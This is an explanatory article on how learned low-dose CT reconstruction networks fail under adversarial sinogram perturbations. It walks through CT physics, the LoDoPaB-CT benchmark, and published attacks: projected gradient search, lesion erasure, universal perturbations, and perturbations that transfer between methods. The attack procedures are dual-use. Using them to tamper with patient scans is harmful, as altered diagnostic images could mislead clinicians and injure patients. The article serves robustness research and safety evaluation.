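# Adversarial robustness of learned low-dose CT reconstruction and the risk to clinical imaging

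## How does a CT scanner make an image, and where do neural networks come in?

Computed tomography (CT) images the inside of the body by taking X-ray measurements from many angles, which software turns into pictures. In low-dose CT, where the patient receives less radiation, trained neural networks increasingly do part of that work. They give better images than classical methods on ordinary measurements, but *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2023) found that tiny changes to the measurements, computed to do as much damage as possible, ruined the networks' images and degraded those from classical methods far less. Both were sensitive to another kind of tiny change, which altered how a lung nodule looked and left the rest of the image nearly intact.

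### From X-ray counts to a sinogram

An X-ray tube rotates around the patient while detectors on the opposite side count the photons (X-ray particles) that pass through along each line. Bone stops more photons than muscle does, and muscle stops far more than the air in the lungs. This weakening of the beam is called attenuation. By the Beer–Lambert law, if N₀ photons set out along a line, N₀ · exp(−p) reach the detector on average, where p is the total attenuation along that line. The scanner estimates p from the measured count N as −ln(N/N₀).

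One such total does not show where along the line the dense tissue lies. Two equally dense spots on the same line, one just under the skin and one beside the spine, lower the count by the same amount. Lines at other angles separate the two, so the tube has to turn. Software arranges the totals in a grid called a sinogram, with beam position along one side and projection angle along the other. The name comes from the sine-shaped track that a single point of the body leaves across the grid as the angle changes.

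Gandikota and colleagues write the whole measurement as one equation:

f = Au + n

Here u is the image, with one attenuation value per pixel. A is the Radon transform, which sums those values along every line, n is the noise, and f is the noisy sinogram the scanner produces. Engineers know A in advance from the scanner's geometry. Reconstruction means estimating u from f.

### Two ways to lower the dose

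X-rays can harm the patient, so radiologists aim to keep the dose as low as reasonably achievable while still producing an image that serves its purpose. A hospital can lower the dose by sending fewer photons along each line or by measuring from fewer angles, and each method damages the sinogram differently.

One way to lower the dose is to use fewer photons. *LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction* (Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) simulates low-dose scans with an average of 4,096 photons sent toward each detector element. If one in fifty gets through, which is roughly what happens behind 20 cm of water, the element counts about 82. Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose typical spread is the square root of its average, so repeated scans of a motionless body would give 82 plus or minus 9, an uncertainty of 11%. After the logarithm,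 the total attenuation along that line is about 3.9, with an error of about 0.11. Where half the photons arrive, the spread is only 45 in 2,048, or 2%. The relative noise is therefore greatest in the beams that have crossed the most tissue. If the hospital cuts the tube output to a quarter, the 11% becomes 22%.

Sparse-view CT measures from fewer angles, which can reduce the dose without adding noise to the remaining counts. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Jin, McCann and colleagues, 2016) notes that a twentieth of the views means a twentieth of the dose. But fewer views also provide fewer equations for calculating the image. The simulated scans of Leuschner and colleagues use 1,000 angles and 513 beam positions, which give 513,000 measurements for 131,044 unknown pixels, almost four per pixel. The sparse-view scans of apples in *Quantitative Comparison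 of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction Methods* (Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) use 50 angles, which give 68,850 measurements for 944,784 pixels, about one for every fourteen. Many different images fit such a sinogram equally well.

### Filtered back-projection and total variation

The standard linear formula for turning a sinogram into an image is filtered back-projection (FBP). Back-projection smears each measured total evenly along the line it came from and adds up the smears from all angles. Dense structures then stand out, because many smears cross there, but each one also leaves a haze around it. The haze has an exact description. Projecting an image and then back-projecting it weakens every spatial frequency ω, meaning every fineness of detail, in proportion to 1/|ω|. The remedy is to multiply by |ω| beforehand. He and Ma (2018), in *Radon Inversion via Deep Learning*,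 set out the two steps:

1. Filter: take the Fourier transform of the projection at each angle θ, multiply it by |ω| and transform back. Call the result q(s, θ), where s is the beam position.
2. Back-project: the image value at a point (x, y) is the integral of q(x cos θ + y sin θ, θ) over θ from 0 to π.

In the second step, FBP adds up the filtered values of the beams that passed through each pixel, one from each angle. The first step amplifies noise at low dose, because the filter strengthens the finest detail most and photon noise is full of fine detail. Manufacturers and researchers soften the filter to reduce this noise, which makes the image less sharp. With too few angles, the smears no longer cancel and streaks remain.

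Total variation (TV) minimisation replaces the formula with a search. It looks for the image u that makes this sum as small as possible:

½‖Au − f‖² + λ‖∇u‖₁

The first term is the squared mismatch between the measured sinogram and the sinogram that u would produce. The second adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels over the whole image, and λ sets its weight. Noise adds a lot to the second term because it makes small jumps everywhere, while an organ makes large jumps only along its outline. The resulting image tends to have flat regions with clean edges. Faint texture adds as much to the second term as noise of the same size, so it can disappear along with the noise.

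The search takes many rounds of simulating the scan, comparing the result with the measurements and correcting the image. Adler and Öktem (2017) ran 1,000 rounds in *Learned Primal-dual Reconstruction*, which took 64 seconds for one slice of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with 0.4 seconds for FBP. Hospitals use faster related methods, called iterative reconstruction, with other penalties and more detailed models of the noise. According to *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI*, these have gradually replaced FBP, though strong settings at low dose can make images look unnaturally "waxy".

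TV's penalty is a prior, an assumption made before any measurement about what images look like. This one is written by hand and crudely assumes that bodies have few abrupt changes. A neural network can learn a much richer prior from thousands of scans. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), by Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stresses that no processing can restore a detail the scanner failed to measure, and that whatever a network supplies in its place comes from other people's scans.

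### The families of learned reconstructor

A learned reconstructor is a method that uses a trained neural network to produce a CT image from a sinogram. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called parameters. Most networks here learn from training pairs, each made up of a degraded sinogram and a reference image that the method should produce from it. The patient's true anatomy isn't available for comparison, so the reference is itself a reconstruction, made from a scan at normal dose or with all the angles. Training lowers the average squared difference between output and reference across all pairs.

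Averaging preserves common features better than rare ones. When Leuschner and colleagues gave the networks scan data of an apple from only two angles, the reconstructions of their test slice showed a generic round apple with a core but none of the real apple's internal defects.

The simplest family to build is the post-processing network, which cleans up an image that FBP has already made. Jin and colleagues used a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions and combines the results, to compute only the correction to add to the FBP image. The network does not have to learn the geometry of the scan, because FBP has already converted measurements organized by angle and beam position into rows and columns of pixels. FBP-Unet, one of the methods that Gandikota and colleagues attacked, has this design.

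Fully learned networks also handle the geometry. A single layer connecting every measurement to every pixel would need about 67 billion parameters for the simulated scans above. He and Ma's iRadonMap avoids this by following the structure of FBP. One layer learns the filter, and the next learns the back-projection but connects each pixel only to the sinogram points on its own sine-shaped track. An ordinary image network then refines the result. He and Ma trained iRadonMap on 62,899 everyday photographs with simulated sinograms and tested it on patient scans that were not in the training data. Its images looked similar to FBP's at 290 views and above, and had fewer streaks at 145 and 72. He and Ma called these results preliminary.

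An unrolled network is a fixed number of steps of an iterative algorithm, with some parts learned. Adler and Öktem's learned primal-dual is the best-known example here, and it has ten rounds. It keeps two working objects, an image and a companion in the shape of a sinogram. In each round the software

- computes the sinogram of the current image with the known operator A, and a small network combines it with the measured sinogram to update the companion;
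- back-projects the companion, and a second small network uses the result to correct the image.

In the classical algorithm, fixed formulas make both updates. Learned primal-dual starts from a blank image, has about 240,000 parameters and takes roughly 0.6 seconds per slice, compared with 64 seconds for TV minimisation. Adler and Öktem found that the image stayed very poor until the eighth round, when most structures appeared. Every round uses the measured sinogram, but no step forces the final image to be consistent with it.

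Generative models work differently again. A diffusion model trains on CT images alone: software adds random noise to them in stages, and a network learns to take it away. Run from pure noise, the chain of removals yields a plausible slice that belongs to nobody. To reconstruct a real patient, many methods pause after each removal and shift the image towards the measurements:

x ← x − η · ∇‖Ax̂ − f‖²

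Here x is the partly cleaned image, x̂ is the network's current estimate of the clean one, and η is the size of the shift. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compared ten diffusion methods with established ones and found that η is hard to set. If η is small, the image depends mainly on the learned prior. If it is too large, it disrupts the removal of noise, and noise from the measurements dominates the image. The methods recovered fine detail that looked realistic but sometimes differed from the reference. Because the chain starts at random, the same sinogram can also give a different image each time, and ten runs of one method disagreed most along the edges of structures. Gandikota and colleagues did not attack generative models because doing so took too much computation, so their finding covers only the other three families.

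### LoDoPaB-CT, the common test bed

Scanner makers rarely release raw measurements, so researchers have few sinograms to work with. Leuschner and colleagues therefore built LoDoPaB-CT from a public collection of chest CT scans in which radiologists had marked lung nodules. Three of the dataset's makers rated sample slices and removed the noisy scans, leaving 812 patients and more than 40,000 slices. Each slice is cropped to 362 by 362 pixels, covers an area 26 cm across, and serves as a reference image. Gandikota and colleagues ran their attacks on this dataset.

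The sinograms are simulated. The software enlarges each slice to 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, adds up attenuation along 513 parallel beams at each of 1,000 angles, draws a random count of the photons detected from the 4,096 emitted per beam, and takes the logarithm. Enlarging the slice avoids simulating and reconstructing on the same pixel grid, which would make every method look more accurate than it is. Training uses 35,820 pairs from 632 patients, and the remaining patients appear only in validation and testing.

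Leuschner and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their dataset. The simulation leaves out scattered photons and uses parallel beams and flat slices, whereas hospital scanners send a fan or cone of rays through a moving patient. The reference images contain noise, so a method that removed it would score worse. The crop also cuts off the outer body, and networks trained on the dataset are unlikely to do well on whole-body measurements.

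### PSNR, SSIM and data consistency

Two scores compare a reconstruction with its reference. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rests on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel differences:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is usually the difference between the brightest and darkest pixel values in the reference image. The result is in decibels (dB). Higher is better, and each 10 dB increase means the squared error is ten times smaller.

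The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images through a small sliding window, 7 by 7 pixels in LoDoPaB-CT. At each position it multiplies two ratios. The first, (2ab + C₁)/(a² + b² + C₁), compares the average brightness a and b of the two patches. The second, (2c + C₂)/(v + w + C₂), compares their variances v and w with their covariance c, which is large when the patches brighten and darken together. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the denominators from being close to zero. The SSIM is the average of these products over all positions, and it equals 1 for identical images.

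On the part of LoDoPaB-CT whose references stay secret, Leuschner and colleagues obtained these averages, among others:

| Method | Kind | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned primal-dual | unrolled | 36.25 | 0.866 | 874,980 |
| U-Net | post-processing | 36.00 | 0.862 | 613,322 |
| iCTU-Net | fully learned | 33.70 | 0.844 | 147,116,792 |
| TV minimisation | classical | 33.36 | 0.830 | none |
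| FBP | classical | 30.19 | 0.727 | none |

Learned primal-dual scores six decibels higher than FBP, which means its squared error is about a quarter as large. The quarter-decibel gap between the two best networks in the table means little, because scores vary by more than three decibels from image to image. The ranking later changed, and by June 2022 an iterative network called ItNet led the public leaderboard, according to *Near-Exact Recovery for Tomographic Inverse Problems via Deep Learning* (2022).

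Adler and Öktem expected networks that work directly on the sinogram to do better, because a post-processing network can use only the information that FBP preserves. The comparison modestly supports this. Learned primal-dual performed best on LoDoPaB-CT, but when reconstructing an apple from five angles, it missed internal defects that the post-processing networks partly recovered.

The table does not include diffusion models. On a different set of medical scans, with noisy measurements from 80 angles and ring artefacts, Shi and colleagues measured 29.70 dB for the best diffusion model, 30.79 dB for a conventional network trained on pairs, and 14.50 dB for FBP.

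Neither score was designed for detecting disease. For example, a faint nodule 7 mm across covers about ten by ten pixels on LoDoPaB-CT. If it differs from its surroundings by a tenth of the image's range, erasing it from a reconstruction with a PSNR of 36 dB lowers the PSNR by about 0.1 dB. In the comparison by Leuschner and colleagues, one method left the same visible artefact in several images, but its scores did not reveal it. Developers still use these scores to rank new methods, as *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) does.

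Data consistency can be checked without a reference image, by computing the sinogram Aû of the reconstruction û and comparing it with the measured sinogram f. Gandikota and colleagues express the match as a PSNR. The match should be only as close as the noise in f allows, because an image that fits more closely has reproduced the noise. Most of the networks in the comparison came close to the right level on LoDoPaB-CT, although they were not trained for data consistency. The check is weaker when the scan uses few angles, because a wrong image can then fit the sinogram as well as the right one.

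### What is on scanners today

Commercial learned reconstruction dates from 2018, when Canon developed AiCE. GE Healthcare followed with TrueFidelity in 2019. *Impact of an artificial intelligence deep‐learning reconstruction algorithm for CT* reports that Canon trained its network to match high-quality iterative reconstructions, while GE trained its network to match high-quality FBP images. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Low-Dose CT Image Quality Using Deep Learning Reconstruction*, GE paired each FBP image with a low-dose version of the same scan.

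The products also differ in what the network starts from. TrueFidelity and Philips's Precise Image work from the sinogram, while AiCE needs an FBP or iterative image, according to *CT image denoising methods for image quality improvement and radiation dose reduction*. *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT* groups Canon's newer PIQE with AiCE, along with PixelShine and ClariCT.AI, which are not tied to one make of scanner. Canon trained PIQE on scans from an ultra-high-resolution machine, so it sharpens images as well as removing noise, according to *Evaluation of a super‐resolution deep learning reconstruction algorithm in abdominal CT imaging*.

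These labels don't fully specify a product's design. A product that works from the sinogram could resemble iRadonMap, learned primal-dual or neither, and *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction* describes the whole group as heterogeneous in architecture, training data and reference images. Many manufacturers do not disclose the design. When Subtle Medical (2026) announced the FDA's clearance of SubtleHD(CT), which reduces noise in images from scanners of different generations, it did not state the network type or training data. Gandikota and colleagues attacked networks from the research literature and assumed an attacker who knows every parameter.

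## How badly do learned reconstructors fail under worst-case disturbances?

Photon noise raises or lowers each sinogram entry at random. Each pixel draws on hundreds of entries, so many of these errors cancel. An adversarial perturbation can be just as small, but an attacker computes it so that the errors add up. When Gandikota and colleagues applied perturbations smaller than the photon noise, the best network's pixel errors grew about 20-fold, while those of FBP less than doubled.

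### How the attack works

An untargeted attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise ‖N(f + δ) − N(f)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

N is the whole reconstruction method, from sinogram to image, and f is the measured sinogram. The attacker maximises the distance between the attacked and ordinary images, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The constraint allows each sinogram entry to change by at most ε in either direction.

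A LoDoPaB-CT sinogram has 513,000 entries, too many to test every combination of changes. An attacker instead uses backpropagation, the calculation used to train neural networks, to find how a small change to each entry would affect the reconstruction error. The attacker then adjusts the sinogram to increase the error while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

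Gandikota and colleagues used a standard search called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the bound.
2. Reconstruct the image from f + δ and measure its distance from N(f).
3. Use backpropagation to find how each entry of δ affects that distance.
4. Move every entry a small step in the direction that increases the distance.
5. Set any entry that has gone past the bound back to the bound. This is the projection.
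6. Return to step 2.

The search finds a local maximum, which may not be the most damaging disturbance within the bound. Gandikota and colleagues therefore took 20 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the most damaging result. For 100 test images, this requires 10,000 reconstructions per method and per bound, each followed by a backward pass. The damage found is a lower bound on the worst case, because a longer search might find more.

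The attacker in this set-up must have the network's parameters, the scanner's geometry and the patient's own sinogram, and must be able to alter the measurements before the software reads them. Classical methods have no trained parameters, but the attacker still has to trace the effect of each measurement through the calculation. For TV minimisation, Gandikota and colleagues ran 500 iterations of the reconstruction and backpropagated through all of them.

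### How small is a 1% change?

Gandikota and colleagues limited the change to each sinogram entry, ε, to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the clean sinogram's range of values, L. If every entry changes by exactly 1% of L, the mean squared error is (0.01 · L)², and the PSNR between the clean and attacked sinograms is 10 · log₁₀(1/0.0001), or 40 dB. The same calculation gives 32 dB for the 2.5% limit and 26 dB for the 5% limit. The measured PSNRs were slightly higher, at 40.2 to 40.5 dB for the 1% limit, because some entries changed by less than the limit.

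The smallest attack is weaker than the photon noise already in the data, the middle one is somewhat stronger, and the largest is more than three times as strong. The noise is about 1.5% of the data range. This estimate comes from ordinary scans, where the sinogram computed from a network's image matches the measured one at about 36.5 dB, close to the level that noise alone would produce. The networks had trained on noisy sinograms and coped well with this noise.

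### A lesion that disappeared

The first attack on a CT network concerned scans that cover too few directions. Some machines, such as the C-arm scanners used during operations, cannot turn all the way around the patient. FBP images from such limited-angle scans have distorted outlines and heavy streaks. Huang, Würfl and colleagues (2018), in *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*, trained a U-Net to repair them, using 221 slices from 17 patients and simulated scans over 120 degrees. They tested it on one slice from another patient, into which they had inserted a lesion 6 mm across and 200 Hounsfield units brighter than its surroundings. (On this scale of CT brightness, air is −1,000 and water is 0.)

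Without noise, the network restored the outline of the body and the lesion was clearly visible, but the image also contained a false cavity. Huang and colleagues then added ordinary photon noise, at 100,000 photons per detector element. The lesion almost vanished and the patient's skin shifted by up to 1 cm, yet the image still looked realistic. After they retrained the network on noisy data, the lesion reappeared but was smoothed.

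In their third experiment, a deliberate attack, they searched for a perturbation that would make the network's output match its earlier image of the same slice without the lesion. The search gave a 15-by-15-pixel patch around the lesion 100 times more weight than the rest of the slice. It also penalised changes to the input inside that patch, since otherwise it could have erased the lesion from the input. After 32 steps the lesion was gone from the output of both the original network and the one retrained on noise, but a viewer could still make it out in the input image. Most of the change lay outside the patch, which could work because distant pixels affect each point of a U-Net's output.

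This evidence is thin because it comes from one slice and one artificial lesion. Huang and colleagues also perturbed the FBP image rather than the sinogram, so the perturbation may not match any error a detector could produce. They thought such perturbations unlikely in practice, but still concluded that learned reconstruction was not ready for clinical use until researchers had studied these effects properly.

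### Tiny perturbations, card symbols and extra views

A year later, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) reported a broader test of six networks, four for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and two for CT. The CT networks, Ell 50 and Med 50, both use the post-processing U-Net of Jin and colleagues and work from 50 views. They differ only in their training images, which were 475 synthetic pictures of ellipses for Ell 50 and 475 real CT images from the Mayo Clinic for Med 50.

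The search differs from the one above in an instructive way. Antun and colleagues perturb the image and then simulate the scan of the perturbed image. In the notation used here, they look for the image change r that maximises

½‖N(f + Ar) − N(f)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The size of r has no hard limit, but the second term penalizes large changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the change passes through the scanner model A, the attacked sinogram is what the machine would record from a very slightly different patient. Readers can also compare the original and perturbed images side by side and judge whether the network should have treated them alike.

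The method has several settings and no rule for when to stop. Antun and colleagues stress that the test can never be unique, because different settings give different worst cases. For CT, they had to replace the plain back-projection in the gradient calculation with FBP, since the search was otherwise hard to tune.

Med 50 produced severe artefacts under a perturbation of this kind. Antun and colleagues called the network only moderately unstable because three of the MRI networks did worse. As a control, they gave the same data to a classical method that combines TV with another penalty on complex images, but they had computed the perturbation against the network, so they did not test the classical method on its own worst case. They also showed the failure of Med 50 on an example image and did not report an average over a test set.

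In their second test, Antun and colleagues inserted small but clearly visible details, card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to stand in for features such as a small tumour. None of them appeared in Ell 50's reconstruction, which the team did not find entirely surprising because the network had trained only on ellipses. But unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the MRI networks recovered symbols absent from their training data. Those two were among the networks that tiny perturbations damaged most.

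In the third test, Antun and colleagues varied the number of views. They took sinograms with 1,000 views and kept every second line, every third, and so on up to every thirtieth, which left between 500 and about 33 views. With a classical method, more views mean a better image. Ell 50's images became steadily worse as the number of views rose, and Med 50's did too, though less steeply. This is probably because these networks compute a correction for the streaks that 50 views leave behind, and they still apply it when the streaks are different or absent. A hospital that changed its scan protocol would then need a new network for each setting.

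In the journal version, Antun and colleagues (2020) also considered how common such failures might be. They added random noise to a damaging perturbation for one of the MRI networks, and the artefact remained. Harmful perturbations therefore seem to fill a region around the worst case and so have some probability of arising by chance. Antun and colleagues did not estimate that probability, and they ran this experiment only for MRI.

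### Six methods under the same attack

Gandikota and colleagues attacked every method with perturbations computed against that method, which closed the gap in the control. They compared two classical methods with four networks on the first 100 images of the LoDoPaB-CT test set. The networks were FBP-Unet, iRadonMap, learned primal-dual and learned gradient descent, which is a simpler unrolled network. They trained iRadonMap themselves and used pretrained versions of the other three networks from earlier work.

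The table shows the average PSNR without an attack and under two of the bounds, and the typical pixel error before and after the 1% attack. The pixel error is 10^(−PSNR/20), as a fraction of the image's brightness range.

| Method | No attack (dB) | 1% bound (dB) | Pixel error, no attack → 1% bound | 5% bound (dB) | Lipschitz lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 30.37 | 25.18 | 3.0% → 5.5% | 13.02 | 15 |
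| TV minimisation | 31.62 | 25.20 | 2.6% → 5.5% | 12.99 | 17 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.55 | 21.14 | 1.9% → 8.8% | 8.64 | 30 |
| FBP-Unet | 35.47 | 18.39 | 1.7% → 12% | 7.38 | 47 |
| iRadonMap | 33.94 | 17.98 | 2.0% → 13% | 6.24 | 44 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.73 | 9.47 | 1.6% → 34% | 0.36 | 143 |

Under the smallest attack, every network does worse than both classical methods, reversing the usual ranking. Learned primal-dual drops from first place to last, and its typical pixel error grows from 1.6% to 34% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixels. At the 2.5% bound it scores 3.38 dB, which is worse than a uniform mid-grey image would score (at least 6 dB, because no pixel could be wrong by more than half the range).

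Images from the classical methods also become very poor at the 5% bound, with a typical error of 22%. FBP and TV minimisation have about the same PSNR at every bound, but TV preserves structure better, with an SSIM of 0.615 at the 1% bound compared with 0.448 for FBP and 0.164 for learned primal-dual.

The last column gives a lower bound on each method's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of image change to sinogram change that any perturbation could produce. Computing the constant exactly is impractical even for networks of moderate size. Gandikota and colleagues measured the ratio for 1,500 attacks on each method and kept the largest. The ratio depends on the units and on the number of pixels and measurements, so it is useful only for comparing methods. The largest ratio found was 143 for learned primal-dual and 15 for FBP.

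Learned primal-dual's collapse in the first experiment may be partly an accident of that particular trained copy. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the attack on a version of the dataset with fewer measurements, made with 200 projection beams. The gap between classical and learned methods remained. At the 1% bound, FBP fell from 28.38 to 25.26 dB, while the networks ended between 17.75 and 22.44 dB. But learned primal-dual, at 17.75 dB, was now close to iRadonMap's 18.46 dB, and at the 5% bound iRadonMap was slightly worse. Fewer measurements at least doubled the Lipschitz lower bound of nearly every method, as expected for a harder problem, but learned primal-dual's fell from 143 to 108. Learned gradient descent was the most stable network in both experiments.

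### Ruined images that still fit the sinogram

A software check that compared these bad images with the measurements would hardly detect the problem, because on a real scanner it would have only the attacked sinogram for comparison. Under the 1% attack, FBP-Unet's image has a typical pixel error of 12%, but the sinogram computed from it matches the attacked one at 35.71 dB. An ordinary FBP-Unet image matches its sinogram at 36.47 dB, so the attack increases the mismatch only from 1.5% to 1.6% of the range. Learned gradient descent gives similar results.

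Large errors in an image may have little effect on the measurements because each measurement is a sum along a line. Fine bright and dark stripes may be strong in the image and still nearly cancel in most of the sums. This also makes localized attacks on a single nodule possible.

Gandikota and colleagues were most struck by learned primal-dual. At the 5% bound, its images score 0.36 dB but match the attacked sinogram at 28.72 dB, which is remarkably close for images that are almost entirely wrong. The mismatch is still 3.7% of the range, more than twice the usual level, and at the 1% bound it is 5.3%. A check calibrated to the photon noise would catch both. On the dataset with fewer measurements, iRadonMap's match fell as low as 15 dB, so checking data consistency exposes some networks' failures much more readily than others'.

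### One perturbation for every patient

The attacks so far require the patient's own sinogram. A universal perturbation does without it. The attacker looks for a single δ that does the most total damage over a set of example scans:

maximise Σᵢ ‖N(fᵢ + δ) − N(fᵢ)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Gandikota and colleagues optimised one such perturbation per method and per bound, using 500 passes through 100 sinograms, then added it to 100 unseen sinograms. At the 1% bound, learned primal-dual fell from 35.92 to 7.93 dB on the unseen scans, iRadonMap from 34.19 to 16.29, FBP-Unet from 35.67 to 18.59 and learned gradient descent from 34.74 to 19.04. FBP and TV minimisation both ended at 23.27 dB. The damage was within about 1 dB of that on the scans used for optimisation, so the perturbations were not specific to those scans.

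On the 100 images that both experiments share, the universal perturbation did more damage to all six methods than the earlier perturbations made for each image separately. FBP scored 22.87 dB under the universal perturbation and 25.18 dB under the individual ones, and learned primal-dual scored 7.19 dB and 9.47 dB. This should not have happened if the individual search had found the worst case, because the attacker could always use the universal perturbation on each image.

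Because FBP is linear, adding δ to any sinogram adds the same image, FBP applied to δ, to the reconstruction. The worst perturbation is essentially the same for every patient, so both searches had the same target. The 500-pass search probably found a more damaging perturbation because 20 steps were too few for the other search. The individual results in the table are therefore lower bounds on the worst-case damage, for classical methods as well as networks. At the 1% bound, the gap between classical methods and networks remains under the stronger search.

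### Attacks that carry over to other methods

An attacker who cannot obtain a network's parameters can compute a perturbation for another method and hope it also works on that network. Gandikota and colleagues tested every pairing of methods at the 2.5% bound. Each row of the table is the method they computed the perturbation for, each column is the method that reconstructed the attacked sinogram, and the entries are PSNR in dB.

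| Computed for | FBP | TV | Learned gradient descent | FBP-Unet | iRadonMap | Learned primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.4 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 35.7 |
| FBP | 18.7 | 18.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| TV | 19.2 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Learned gradient descent | 21.2 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| FBP-Unet | 22.0 | 21.4 | 18.0 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
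| iRadonMap | 20.7 | 19.9 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| Learned primal-dual | 26.4 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 26.2 | 3.4 |

The perturbation computed for FBP is the most worrying one in practice because FBP is a textbook formula, so an attacker needs only the scanner's geometry and the patient's sinogram to compute it. It brings every network down to about 16 dB, a typical pixel error of around 16%, and degrades the networks more than it degrades FBP. It also harms TV minimisation exactly as much as TV's own perturbation does. Perturbing the sinogram in some directions evidently harms every method, presumably because of what the scanner measures rather than how any one method works.

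Universal perturbations also transfer between reconstructors. The perturbation computed for FBP at the 5% bound reduced the four networks to between 7.7 and 10.6 dB on unseen scans. An attacker could compute it without access to the network or the patient's data. At that size, though, it is three times as strong as the photon noise and reduces FBP to 10.3 dB as well.

Perturbations computed for every other method badly damage learned primal-dual, but its own perturbation leaves the other methods above 25 dB. Gandikota and colleagues report this without giving a reason. The most natural explanation is that learned primal-dual has two kinds of weakness. It shares the weaknesses that the scanner imposes on every method, which is why the FBP perturbation works on it. Training has also left it extremely sensitive in some directions of its own. The search for a perturbation follows the steepest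 direction it can find, so it ends up in these directions, where other methods have no particular weakness.

Two details fit this account. First, by a rough estimate, the learned primal-dual perturbation raises FBP's error about as much as random noise of the same size would. Photon noise of 1.5% leaves FBP with an error of at most 3%, so FBP roughly doubles random noise. Adding random noise of 2.25%, the size of this perturbation, would bring the total error to around 5.4% at most, and the observed error is 4.8%. Second, learned primal-dual was much less extreme on the dataset with fewer measurements, which used a different trained copy.

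Another possible explanation is the network's design. Learned primal-dual uses the measured sinogram in every round, so a perturbation can act repeatedly. But learned gradient descent also uses the sinogram in every round, and it is the most stable of the four networks. Researchers could test this explanation by training several copies of learned primal-dual from different random starting points and trying each copy's perturbation on the others. If the weakness is specific to one copy, its perturbation should do little harm to the others.

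### Diffusion-based reconstructors

None of these experiments covers diffusion models, which have since become a major line of research. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published worst-case attack on a diffusion-based CT reconstructor. The recent work it found on adversarial perturbations in CT, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026), studies a network that grades CT images rather than reconstructing them.

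The recent benchmarks of diffusion models for CT do not optimise their disturbances to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Shi and colleagues simulated five set-ups with few views, noise and ring artefacts. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) used simulated scans of walnuts. One of its stability tests reconstructed ten slices from 16 angles, each with 40 random draws of noise. The PSNR of TV minimisation varied by only 0.05 dB between draws. It varied by 0.28 dB for DiffPIR, one of the better diffusion methods, and by 0.5 dB for diffusion posterior sampling, which shifts the image towards the measurements after each removal of noise.

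These variations are all small, but they are weak evidence about worst cases. Learned primal-dual also copes well with random noise. When Denker and colleagues reduced the noise to zero with 128 angles, TV minimisation improved from 31.3 to 42.6 dB, while diffusion posterior sampling stayed at about 27 dB. The mismatch between its images and the measurements was also 130 times larger than the remaining noise could explain. Other generative methods, including DiffPIR, did improve with cleaner data, so the problem is how diffusion posterior sampling uses the measurements.

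In a theoretical analysis, *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that diffusion posterior sampling is stable under ordinary measurement noise in linear problems, which include idealised CT, but vulnerable to outliers, meaning grossly wrong measurements. Outliers are nearly the opposite of the attacks above, which change every entry slightly.

The closest direct evidence comes from MRI, where *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) continues a line of attacks on reconstruction networks. In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues trained a diffusion model and two conventional networks on brain scans from 1,970 people. They computed perturbations with full knowledge of a conventional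 network, then added them to the data that the diffusion model reconstructed. A perturbation with an overall size of 1% of the measured signal distorted grey matter in the diffusion model's images in a way that a clinician could mistake for real anatomy. Larger perturbations produced a grainy pattern like ordinary noise, which Han and colleagues consider harder to recognise as a fault than the artefacts of conventional networks.

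The perturbation was made for a different network, so one made for the diffusion model itself would probably do more harm. It is less certain whether the result extends to CT. At every step, the MRI method of Han and colleagues replaces the measured part of the signal with the recorded values, so the perturbation goes straight into the image. Many CT methods only shift the image part of the way towards the measurements, which might pass on less of the perturbation.

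Nobody seems to have tried the direct attack, partly because it would take so much computation. The diffusion model of Han and colleagues runs its network 2,000 times for one image. Gandikota and colleagues used 10,000 reconstructions per bound, so an attack on that scale would need 20 million network runs per bound, and the attacker would have to backpropagate through all 2,000 runs for each reconstruction. The model also starts from a random point, so a perturbation that works on one reconstruction may fail on the next unless the attacker averages over several. A perturbation computed for FBP would avoid both problems, and such perturbations carried over to every CT network that Gandikota and colleagues tested.

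## Can an attack change a lesion while the image still fits the measurements?

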